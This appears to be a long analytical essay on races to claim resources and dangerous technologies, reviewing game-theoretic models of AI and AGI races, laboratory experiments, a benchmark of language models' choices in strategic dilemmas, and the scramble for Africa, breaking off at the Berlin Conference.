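The range of possible deals narrows slowly at first and then quickly. At 90%, some deals are still possible, but they are so lopsided that the state that is behind has little reason to keep its side. If states value an additional share of the resource as much as the first, all they can gain from a deal is avoiding the cost of the race, however early the talks begin.

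Signing early doesn't solve the commitment problem, because the eventual winner may be strong enough to break the treaty. Early negotiators need terms that the winner cannot undo alone. For instance, they might put key equipment under joint control or give each side part of its share immediately.

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that governments can reach strong agreements early. When a technology is new, governments do not know what it will do, whether it will work at scale or whether it will be profitable, so they cannot judge what they would lose by accepting a rule. A few states also hold most of the capacity to use it, and their interests differ from other states'. For example, spacefaring states want rules that help them profit from space, while other states want a share of the profits.

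Both obstacles shrink as a technology matures, because knowledge accumulates and other countries catch up. But by then industries, public agencies and habits have formed around the technology, which makes it hard to change direction. Rabitz calls this lock-in. It also affects the weak rules that governments adopted at the start, which later become binding without much change to their content.

His example of a young technology is synthetic biology, the design and re-engineering of living things. Governments and international bodies have produced little for it beyond non-binding guidance, such as the World Health Organization's guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. His example of a mature technology is nuclear power. Within a year of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted two conventions, but these covered only reporting accidents and helping afterwards, not preventing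 them. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety made existing technical standards binding but left monitoring weak.

These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Rabitz chose them as typical, and both depend on a judgement about what governments would have agreed without the obstacles. Weak monitoring of reactors could also mean that governments never wanted foreign inspectors, in which case removing lock-in would have changed nothing. He accepts that states can sometimes overcome unequal capacities by trading concessions on unrelated issues. (Treaties that governments concluded before anyone could exploit a resource are a harder test of his claim.)

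The case for early agreement depends on governments not knowing who will win, whereas Rabitz is concerned with ignorance about the technology itself. Governments can have one kind of ignorance without the other. If geologists have mapped a seabed deposit but nobody knows whose machines will reach it first, both arguments favour early talks. If one state has the only lander and nobody knows how much ice a lunar crater holds, both suggest that talks will be difficult.

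MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree more directly with Rabitz about timing. They expect the likely winner to become clearer over time, whereas Rabitz expects capacities to be most unequal at the beginning and to even out later. Who is right probably depends on whether rivals can copy the technology faster than the leader can improve it. *Don't bet the future* adds a third possibility, that uncertainty about AI will persist. On that view, nobody can count on winning a bid for dominance, which makes cooperation safer. A range of deals would then stay possible for longer, provided leaders recognise how little they know.

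Lock-in also gives governments a reason to start early. If later negotiators tend to make whatever rules already exist binding, even a non-binding declaration may shape the eventual treaty, so its content deserves care while states still give up little by signing it.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* argues for a compromise in which regulators act early and revise the rules as they learn. This suits safety standards better than the division of a resource, because each review gives the state that has gained most since the last one a chance to demand a larger share. Negotiators could limit this danger by fixing the shares at the start and leaving only technical rules open to revision.

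### How speed can help

Technology can also shorten the time it takes to detect cheating. Fearon notes that satellites made arms control treaties possible by making them easier to monitor. In the repeated game above, if a state needs ten periods to answer a breach, restraint fails once the chance that the game ends exceeds about 2% per period, but if it needs only two, that threshold rises to about 25%. But a state has to respond as well as detect, because spotting a rival's base by telescope within hours of its landing does not remove the base.

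Urgency may speed up the talks. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states choose between two deals, each favouring one side, and both hold out hoping the other will give in. States that care more about the future hold out longer because they give more weight to the long-run benefits of the better deal. Concern for the future therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, even though it also makes the agreement easier to keep.

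Suppose an agreement would produce a benefit of 1 a year for two states to divide, each state loses 0.1 a year without one, and the discount rate is 5%. If the states do not settle at once, his formula gives an expected delay of 4 years when the choice is between a 60–40 and a 40–60 split, and 20 years when it is between 80–20 and 20–80.

If there is also a 10% chance each year that the contest ends, leaving both sides with nothing more to gain, holding out becomes less attractive. The expected delay falls to 16 months for the narrow dispute and just under 7 years for the wide one. The chance that the contest ends before the states agree is about 12% for the narrow dispute and 40% for the wide one, compared with 29% and 67% if they had kept bargaining at their old pace. Faster bargaining removes part of the risk, and a larger share of it when the two sides start closer together.

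The gains from agreement may also grow so large that the division matters less. If each state lost 1 a year by failing to agree, instead of 0.1, the expected delay in the narrow dispute would drop from 4 years to about 17 months, even without the risk of an ending. A government offered a tenth of an enormous resource might reasonably accept rather than gamble on getting more. This reasoning applies much less if states want the resource for power over each other rather than for what it can produce, because a state with a tenth of the resource is still nine times weaker than a rival with the rest, however large the total.

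## Theory: technology races in which everyone shares the danger

A state that stays out of a race for land or minerals loses little besides the prize. A race for a powerful technology can also harm states that stay out, because if one government rushes an advanced AI system or an engineered pathogen into use and loses control of it, the damage may reach every country. Economists and philosophers have built models to test whether this shared danger makes rivals careful, and their results conflict.

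### Spending a lead on safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams compete to build AI first. Each team has a given capability and chooses how many precautions to take, knowing that precautions slow it down. The fastest team always wins, and its precautions alone determine the chance of disaster.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between two states that know each other's capability. Suppose full precautions reduce a state's capability by one unit and rule out disaster, half precautions leave a 50% chance of disaster, and the loser gets nothing even if the winner's technology is safe. The laggard would then drop every precaution to win, so the leader can sacrifice no more capability for safety than the size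 of its lead. A lead of 0.2 units allows a fifth of full precautions and leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If losing safely is instead worth half as much as winning, the laggard has less reason to gamble, and the same lead leaves a 60% chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then add luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. When two states are level and one cuts its precautions by a tenth, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if decisiveness is 1 on their scale, but to 73% if it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. If two states know they are level and the loser gets nothing, the model's chance of disaster is zero at a decisiveness of 2, 50% at 4 and 80% at 10.

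Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that governments that expect rapid progress probably also believe the race is decisive. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and in secret, though the war could explain the spending and secrecy equally well.

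Learning how capable a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. When decisiveness is 10 and the loser gets nothing, two states that learn they are equally capable face an 80% chance of disaster. The chance is about 59% if they learn that one leads by half a unit, and about 18% if it leads by a full unit. A large lead lets the leader take precautions without much fear of losing. In a simulation of many such races, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was higher.

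They use long-range missiles to illustrate the danger of secrecy. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how a mistaken fear can speed up a race, but it is a poor test of the model because the two sides were competing to have more weapons, and it isn't clear that they skimped on precautions to do so.

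### A loss that cancels out

Tan (2026) gives the bleakest answer in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. The first state to deploy takes the prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same loss if it is unsafe.

Suppose the prize is worth 60, deploying the system costs 10, it has a 50% chance of being safe, and a disaster would do 100 in damage to each state. The state that goes first expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30. The other state gets no prize but bears the same risk, so it expects −50. Going first is better by 20. If a disaster would do 1,000 in damage instead, the leader expects −480 and the follower −500, and the difference is still 20. The damage is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them.

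Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes over which states deploy at an expected loss. In this example, the region begins at a prize of 20 and ends at 120 if a disaster causes a loss of 100, or at 1,020 if it causes a loss of 1,000. A worse disaster therefore doesn't change the decision to race, but it widens the range of prizes for which racing brings an expected loss.

Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account. A state that refrains from a first strike can survive, because its rival also fears retaliation. The damage from a nuclear war therefore deters striking but not waiting.

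The danger can even lead states to hurry. Suppose each state thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only a 40% chance. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of damage, each state expects 600 units of damage if its rival goes first and 500 if it goes first itself. It would then deploy a system with no economic value just to keep its rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

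Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys. Both would then get 0, which is better than −30, so a state that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Tan defends the omission by saying that the race is already under way and that each side should treat the other's acceleration as given. The cancelling is correct on that assumption, but the model does not explain why a state should be so sure of its rival, and in a stag hunt that belief causes the race.

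One of Tan's proposed remedies is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 45% before states waited until the prize justified the risk to both of them. If a disaster cost 1,000, the share would have to be almost half. A winner with overwhelming power could refuse to pay, which is the commitment problem again. Tan also suggests that each developer post a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to one state, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against global ruin. (Smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments.)

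### If the rival might hold back

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats a rival's restraint as a real possibility. In its model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. If either accelerates, both suffer harm when AGI arrives.

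Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 0, and a country that accelerates alone comes first 80% of the time. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's expected prize from 50 to 80. If acceleration by either country does both of them a harm of 20, the gain of 30 outweighs the harm, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 40, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to stay careful as long as the other does. Both accelerating is still stable, because a country whose rival has accelerated suffers the same harm whether or not it accelerates too.

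Raising the loser's payoff also reduces the incentive to accelerate. If coming second is worth 40 instead of 0, accelerating alone gains only 18, and a shared loss of 20 is enough to make mutual care stable. In this model, governments can therefore work on how large both sides believe the danger to be, how much the loser receives, and how well each side can check what the other is doing.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a technology race in which both competitors share the danger. Two firms advance their technologies at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Each further step by the leader risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to states.

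If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends. Beyond some level of technology, neither firm wants to continue if its rival has stopped, so a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. But firms that care only about profit will accept a lot of danger before they reach that level. The parameters of one numerical example imply a total risk of disaster between 44% and 78% before the firms stop.

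When news of a stop arrives too slowly, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium, one in which disaster is certain. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps raising the danger. But faster detection does not always help. If firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, each can be tempted by quicker news to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

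In the second model of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. Firms can "pace" the technology by keeping it level with safety research.

Whether firms race depends on the risk they would face by racing. With one set of parameters, in which safety advances at half a racing firm's top speed, firms cannot sustain pacing if the chance of disaster is below about 39% per period. Above about 63%, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Greater danger therefore favours restraint in this model, whereas in Tan's it has no effect on the decision to race.

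Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, how long that delay can be before pacing fails depends on the danger. With the same parameters and a constant risk once technology passes safety, firms facing a 59% chance of disaster per period can tolerate a delay about seven times as long as firms facing a 45% chance. Pacing can also fail if it starts late. A leader already far beyond what safety research can handle may lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing.

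### When a state might pause alone

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find conditions in which a state should pause its pursuit of superintelligence even if its rival does not. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. In their model, each of two states chooses once between racing and pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins.

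Suppose the states are equally capable and a safe loss is worth nothing. With little uncertainty about who will win, a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state does better by pausing, whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by less. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding about decisiveness.

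Unequal capability can lead two states to make different choices. Suppose the stronger state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The stronger state then pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the weaker one races because it otherwise has little chance of winning.

The case for pausing alone depends on "pause" meaning slow, careful development. When one of two equally capable states pauses and the other races, the one that pauses still wins about 18% of the time, and its win is safe. A state that stopped altogether could not win, so its rival's 15% risk would remain whether it stopped or raced, and the harm from a catastrophe would cancel out of its choice, as it does for Tan. A mutual halt could still be stable, because racing would then create a danger that stopping avoids.

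Roussel and colleagues also argue that such a moratorium is becoming more plausible, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they don't measure how much of the prize any government would give up to avoid the danger. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

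### Changing one assumption

The models differ mainly on whether a state reduces the danger to itself by holding back. It might, either because its rival follows its example or because a careful state still has a chance of winning. If neither is true, the state faces the same shared loss whether or not it holds back, so only the prize affects its choice.

Every row of the table below except the last uses the same figures. The winner gets 100 and the loser 0. A state that hurries beats a careful one 80% of the time, but hurrying reduces its payoff by 5. Haste also does 200 in expected damage to each state. This damage occurs if either state hurries, unless otherwise noted in the table.

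| What state A assumes | A's payoff if it holds back | A's payoff if it hurries | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B will hurry whatever A does | −180 | −155 | Hurry |
| B will hold back whatever A does | 50 | −125 | Hold back |
| B will see A's choice and copy it | 50 | −155 | Hold back |
| B will hurry, but haste does damage only if the hasty state wins | −140 | −155 | Hold back |
| B will hurry, but the loser gets 90 | −108 | −110 | Hold back |

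If A is sure that B will hurry, A should hurry too, even if the damage rises from 200 to 2,000. But A should hold back if B will copy what it sees, which is why observation and repeated choice matter so much in Fudenberg and Koh's models. If B learns of A's restraint too late to respond, A should hurry, just as it would against a rival certain to hurry. A generous share for the loser also favors restraint, because it makes winning worth so little extra that even the small drawback of hurrying outweighs it.

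None of these payoffs has been measured. Roussel and colleagues took their 15% risk from surveys of AI researchers, which record opinions about events that have never happened. If the risk is 5%, their threshold for a stable mutual pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9, while the threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to 5.2. No one knows how a government would weigh a catastrophe against victory, or whether rival governments would weigh them the same way. The models therefore cannot show which game the United States and China are in.

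The behavior of governments does not settle the matter either. Tan points out that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster. That fits a model in which danger deters nobody, but it fits equally well if the governments thought the danger was small, or if each would gladly have slowed down but expected the other not to.

### Is a slow approach safer?

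In a 2025 paper for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argued that a long, ambiguous approach to powerful AI is more dangerous than haste. Miles Brundage argued the opposite in another paper for the centre that year.

The RAND model can support either view. In its repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, countries earn something from their progress so far. In the earlier figures, accelerating alone adds 30 to a country's expected prize. Suppose the shared cost is 20, so a country that accelerates alone comes out 10 ahead when AGI arrives, but careful development earns 2 more per round until then. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, countries can expect nine rounds before it does. Careful development then earns them 18 more, which exceeds the 10 from accelerating, so they hold back. If the chance is 50%,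 they can expect only one such round, which earns them 2 more, so they accelerate. This example supports Brundage's view that haste is the danger.

Now suppose the shared cost is 40, so that a country that accelerates alone ends up 10 worse off when AGI arrives but earns 2 more per round until then. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the extra earnings last nine rounds on average and outweigh the loss, so the countries race. If the chance is 50%, they hold back. A long approach to AGI is now the dangerous one, as Kreps held. The answer therefore depends on whether accelerating is profitable before AGI arrives. It probably is for companies that can sell each improvement, but a large enough shared cost would outweigh those sales unless the wait were very long.

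Uncertainty can also make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that cutting corners is less attractive when competitors are unsure whether extra effort will win the race. But if they are unsure whether a rival has stopped, both sides may keep racing. A long lead-up in which governments know little about the technology but a good deal about each other may therefore be fairly safe. A race in which everyone knows what to build but nobody knows how far the others have got is much more worrying.

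Extra time is also more valuable when safety research advances quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, suppose racing carries a constant 26% chance of disaster per period once technology outruns safety. The firms cannot sustain pacing if safety advances at half a racing firm's top speed, but at nine-tenths of that speed, pacing is stable and constant racing is not, even though the technology is just as dangerous.

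## Experiments and simulated crises

In the models so far, rivals calculate well and expect each other to do the same. Experimenters have tested this assumption by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the games. Most are students who earn about $20, far less than a government has at stake in a seabed deposit.

### Do people race as early as theory predicts?

El Mutún, a remote iron ore deposit in Bolivia, was open to private investors from the 1980s, but for two decades nobody would pay the high cost of developing it. In late 2005, after commodity prices had risen, the Brazilian company EBX took it before rivals based in China and India could. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) opens with this case and recreates the situation in a laboratory.

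In an experiment described in a 2008 working paper by Anderson and colleagues, 72 students watched a project's value move up and down on a screen. The value started at 50 and tended to rise, but the project could vanish at any moment. Each student had a private cost between 50 and 80, and the first to invest earned the project's value minus their own cost. The students played ten rounds alone and then 25 in groups of three, in which the two slower students got nothing.

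Students playing alone typically waited until the project was worth about 80 or 87, depending on how its value grew. With two rivals, they took it at about 66 or 67, close to the theoretical prediction. At first, students with rivals held out for a profit of 7 or 8 points, almost exactly what theory predicts for players who all add a fixed margin to their costs. The margin then shrank by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round, so they ended up taking the project at a somewhat lower value than this version of the theory predicts.

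Most students also invested too early when they had no rivals, so some early claims that look like racing may just be impatience.

The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5% of the time. This agrees with Lueck and Miceli's expectation that the claimant with the lowest cost will move just before its nearest competitor.

Half of the students faced a project that grew nearly twice as fast as the other half's and was more than twice as likely to vanish at each moment. Students playing alone settled for less when the project changed faster (about 80 instead of 87), but rivals took it at much the same value in both versions. Faster growth would therefore bring a race forward in time, because the project reaches the mid-60s sooner, without making rivals accept a worse bargain. The theory of claim races led to the same conclusion,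 that speed shortens the coordination window but does not create the temptation. (Growth and the risk of vanishing changed together in this experiment, so their separate effects are unknown.)

### Fast change and fast reaction

Technology can change both how quickly a prize becomes worth taking and how quickly rivals can respond to each other. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested the effect of response time while keeping everything else the same.

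Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, then changed partners. If both cooperated, each earned points at a rate of 10. If only one defected, the defector earned 14 or 18, depending on the version, and the other earned nothing. If both defected, each earned 4 or 8. Some students made one choice for the whole minute, some chose in eight turns of 7.5 seconds, and 38 could switch at any instant.

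When players chose only once, the median pair spent none of the minute in mutual restraint. The share was 25% when players had eight turns and 89% when they could switch at any instant. Under the harshest payoffs, it was zero with eight turns but 81% with instant switching.

Students who could switch freely typically responded to a defection in about 0.6 seconds, so defecting first earned almost nothing. When someone defected with more than ten seconds left, the pair later returned to mutual restraint 85% of the time. Most pairs held back until the last few seconds, when little time was left to retaliate.

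Friedman and Oprea then derived a formula for the share of the contest that the median pair spends in mutual restraint:

1 − √2 · *xτ*/(10 − *y*)

Here *x* is what a lone defector earns, *y* is what each player earns if both defect, and *τ* is the time it takes to respond, as a fraction of the whole contest. They tested the formula in new sessions with *x* = 18, *y* = 4 and between two and 60 turns a minute. The results closely matched the formula's predictions. Restraint never took hold with two or four turns, but with 60 it was nearly as common as when students could switch at any instant.

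In the formula, response time matters only relative to the length of the contest. The table below applies the same formula and payoffs to contests that last years instead of seconds. It illustrates the reasoning and is not a forecast.

| Length of the contest | Restraint if a response takes one year | Restraint if a response takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 93% | 86% |
| 20 years | 79% | 58% |
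| 8 years | 47% | 0% |
| 4 years | 0% | 0% |

Halving the length of the contest weakens restraint as much as doubling the time governments take to respond to a breach. Faster technology therefore weakens restraint if it shortens the contest while governments still need two years to notice a breach, argue about it and agree on sanctions. It can also strengthen restraint, if better monitoring lets governments respond sooner in a contest of the same length. If the contest and the response speed up in proportion, the level of restraint stays the same.

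Friedman and Oprea never varied the length of the contest, so we can only infer the effect of length from their formula. Their students could also retaliate with one keystroke, and a defector could go back to cooperating with little lasting harm to anyone, advantages that states often lack. For a claim that is hard to reverse, such as a base on the best site on the Moon, the last few seconds of the experiment are probably a better guide than the rest of the minute.

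### When one side is about to grow stronger

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested whether a longer future makes conflict more likely when power is shifting. In the experiment, 72 students played in pairs, dividing a resource worth 1 in each round. One student proposed a split, and the other could accept it or force a lottery whose winner took the whole resource from then on. The lottery cost each student 0.2.

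The student who proposed the split had a 30% chance of winning a lottery in the first round and a 70% chance in every later round, so the student who received the offer was about to become much weaker. Half of the students knew that each round had a 30% chance of being followed by another, and the other half knew that the chance was 70%.

In theory, an offer of 0.73 is enough to avoid a lottery when the chance of another round is 30%. When the chance is 70%, the weakening student should reject any first offer, even the whole resource. The behavior of Tingley's students changed in the predicted direction, but by much less than the theory implies.

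| First offers rejected, once students had experience | 30% chance of another round | 70% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% |

The difference across all offers could easily be chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test), but the difference for generous offers probably is not (p < 0.01). Students with a short future also forced many lotteries that, according to the theory, they should have avoided. They did so partly because the offers they received averaged only 0.63.

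McBride and Skaperdas (2009), working independently with a different model, also found in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* that subjects were more likely to choose a risky conflict when the future mattered more.

Neither result shows that faster shifts in power cause more conflict. All of Tingley's students faced the same shift, from 30% to 70%, and only the chance of another round varied. The theory that Tingley tested does make a prediction about the size of the shift. The weakening side should fight if

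*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

where *δ* is the chance of another round, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, and *c* is the cost of fighting. With the experiment's other figures and a 70% chance of another round, fighting becomes the better choice once *p*₂ exceeds about 45%. With a 30% chance of another round, no shift is large enough. Comparing a rise to 40% with a rise to 70% would therefore test directly whether bigger shifts cause more conflict, and Tingley suggested varying the size of the shift in future work.

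Political leaders' greater practice at bargaining may not make them more peaceful than students. Tingley's two groups rejected about the same share of first offers in the first run of the game and differed only after they had gained experience. In a separate class, students who had heard a lecture on repeated games rejected first offers 9 percentage points more often than students who had not, though this difference could be due to chance. Tingley saw no clear reason why leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students.

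### Shared resources and uncertain danger

Fishers, irrigators and herders often limit what they take from a shared resource without an outside authority forcing them to. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner studied how agreements to do this can hold. They compared laboratory groups whose members could talk, groups whose members could punish each other, and groups whose members could talk once and then punish each other. They concluded that self-governance is possible.

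Such promises are easier to enforce in a fishery than in a race to claim resources. A crew that overfishes this year will want to fish again next year, so its neighbours can punish it. But once a state has taken the only good site, its rivals can punish it only through their other dealings with it.

A shared danger can also keep a group cooperating, but only if its members know roughly where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, using experiments modelled on climate talks in which players could avoid a disaster by making enough cuts between them.

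In a simple example, ten countries can each make 10 units of cuts at a cost of 10, and 100 units in total would prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 50. Once nine have made their cuts, the tenth joins in, because paying 10 saves it 50. But if the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150, the tenth country's cuts reduce the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points. That is worth 5 to the country, so it won't pay 10 for it, even though its cuts would be worth 50 to the ten countries together. Uncertainty about the amount needed has turned a game in which countries only had to trust each other to cut into a prisoner's dilemma.

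Barrett and Dannenberg's players behaved much as this reasoning suggests. They were almost certain to avoid the disaster when they knew where the threshold was, even if they did not know how bad the disaster would be. Uncertainty about the threshold's location made cooperation collapse.

In the example, restraint holds if the range of possible thresholds is less than 50 wide and fails if it is wider. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether such a dividing line exists. They found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near the line, so a little more knowledge may save an agreement, or have almost no effect if the remaining uncertainty is too large.

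These experiments suggest another way that rapid change could keep governments racing for a dangerous technology. If a technology changes quickly, engineers have less time to learn how far they can push it before their precautions fail. Governments could then agree on how bad a disaster would be and still race, because none of them would know which step would cause it. This argument extends Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments to a setting they did not test, and it assumes that faster progress makes the threshold for disaster less certain.

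### Language models in simulated crises

In war games, officials or experts play governments in an invented crisis. They face decisions closer to those of real governments and bring experience that students lack. But the designers decide how fast the technology advances and what happens to players who race, so a disastrous outcome may be due more to the rules than to the players. Researchers can run far more games with language models than with officials, which gives them larger samples, but the results still depend on how the crisis is written.

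In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios, ranging from military escalation to medical malpractice. They used GPT-5.1 to write the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks and to fit each to one of six simple games. Each model played against a copy of itself. In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, without knowing what the rival state will choose.

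The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61% of all scenarios. The rate was 77% in the chicken scenarios, 57% in the stag hunts and 47% in the prisoner's dilemmas. Results varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Pairs of different models did 6 points worse on average than models playing against copies of themselves, so playing against a copy made cooperation look easier than it would be between rivals who used different models.

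In every scenario, both sides made a single choice at the same time, so the benchmark cannot show whether faster change or slower reactions make models more likely to defect. Its results will also become outdated quickly. The companies behind two of the 15 models withdrew them before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs. Since more capable models were not consistently more cooperative, newer ones could cooperate more or less.

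The way a scenario was written strongly affected the models' choices. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best joint outcomes in prisoner's dilemmas and chicken by about 11 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. An official who asks a model whether to claim a lunar site might get different advice depending on whether the question includes a payoff table.

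Cobben and colleagues also tested five remedies on six of the models by adding a description of each one to the scenarios. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side, which raised the share of best joint outcomes across all the games from 62% to about 93%. Messages and binding contracts helped overall, but in the game of chicken they raised collisions from 6% of cases to 26% and 38%, respectively. Reassurance makes claiming more attractive in that game, and a model that learned the other side would yield often went straight ahead.

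## Historical cases in which states rushed to claim

Governments have raced to claim both land and sea. The order of events in these cases can show whether claims followed new technology, whether early claimants kept what they took, and whether negotiators ran out of time. Historians know these cases well because a rush took place, so they are not evidence of how often fast technological change leads to one.

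### The partition of Africa

European powers held 10.8% of Africa in 1876 and 90.4% in 1900, according to figures from the geographer Alexander Supan that Lenin quoted (Marxists Internet Archive). By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent.

For most of the nineteenth century, European governments left the interior of Africa alone. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2025) describes how traders, missionaries and colonial agents kept asking for money to expand inland, and how ministers refused because they did not want to pay to govern land of uncertain value. In the early 1880s, these governments began to fear that rivals would shut them out. Exaggerated reports of the Congo's riches led France, Portugal and King Leopold II of Belgium to compete for the mouth of the river.

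Technology had meanwhile made conquest easier. Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2018) list the main changes in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble*. Quinine cut deaths from malaria, steamships and the telegraph made distant territory easier to reach and control, and gunboats and the Maxim gun, an early machine gun, gave small European forces a huge advantage.

The dates fit the argument only loosely. Steamers were already on the Niger in the 1830s, and in 1854 a British expedition there showed that regular doses of quinine could keep a crew alive. Hiram Maxim did not build his gun until about 1884, when the scramble had already begun. Defenders of the technological explanation could reply that breech-loading rifles spread through European armies only around 1870, and that the tools worked best in combination. Nobody could have partitioned the interior in 1800, so the first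 link holds in that sense. But the technology does not explain why governments moved in the 1880s rather than ten years earlier or later.

### Rival explanations for the scramble

Historians have disagreed about the cause of European imperialism for more than a century. Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981) treats technology as central, arguing that cheap and effective means of conquest mattered as much as the motives for it. J. A. Hobson's *Imperialism* (1902) blames finance. In his account, the rich saved more than industry at home could profitably use, so financiers pressed governments to secure places to invest abroad. This does not easily explain why British investors sent far more money to the Americas and Australasia than to the new colonies in tropical Africa.

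Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher (1961) argued that political upheavals within Africa drew Britain in, mainly to protect its route to Asia. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, with the Suez Canal at stake, and then took land farther south partly to make Egypt secure. If they are right, Britain might have acted much as it did even if weapons and medicine had improved more slowly.

Frankema and colleagues found that Africa accounted for a tiny share of Britain's imperial trade, which fits Robinson and Gallagher's account. West Africa's share of French imperial trade, however, was significant and growing, and in 1879 France began to survey a route from the Senegalese coast to the Niger. West African export prices had been rising for decades, and the rise accounted for 55% of the growth in the value of exports to France between 1853 and 1885. Frankema and colleagues conclude that falling costs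 and rising revenues together made partition politically defensible. That is close to the break-even point at which the theory of claim races predicts that rivals will move. But they do not think trade alone explains the scramble, and also give weight to prestige, religious zeal, tensions within Europe and African politics.

Many colonies did not repay what they cost. Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback, in *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), found that after the mid-1880s British investors generally earned less in the empire than they could elsewhere, while taxpayers at home paid heavily for its defence. Sub-Saharan exports did grow, from about £71 million in 1897 to £184 million in 1913, according to figures that Frankema and colleagues cite, but their prices were by then falling relative to those of imports.

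The theory predicts poor returns, but returns would also have been poor if ministers wanted prestige or believed the exaggerated reports about the Congo. These causes cannot be separated, because the partition of Africa happened only once and too much else changed at the same time. Within fifteen years, Germany and Italy had completed their unification, Egypt had come under its creditors' control, and armies had new rifles.

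### What the Berlin Conference settled

European governments quickly wrote rules for claiming territory in Africa. Fourteen states met in Berlin from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885 (German Federal Foreign Office, *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*). None was a sub-Saharan African state. The conference dealt mainly with free trade and shipping on the Congo and the Niger, but two articles of the General Act covered new claims.

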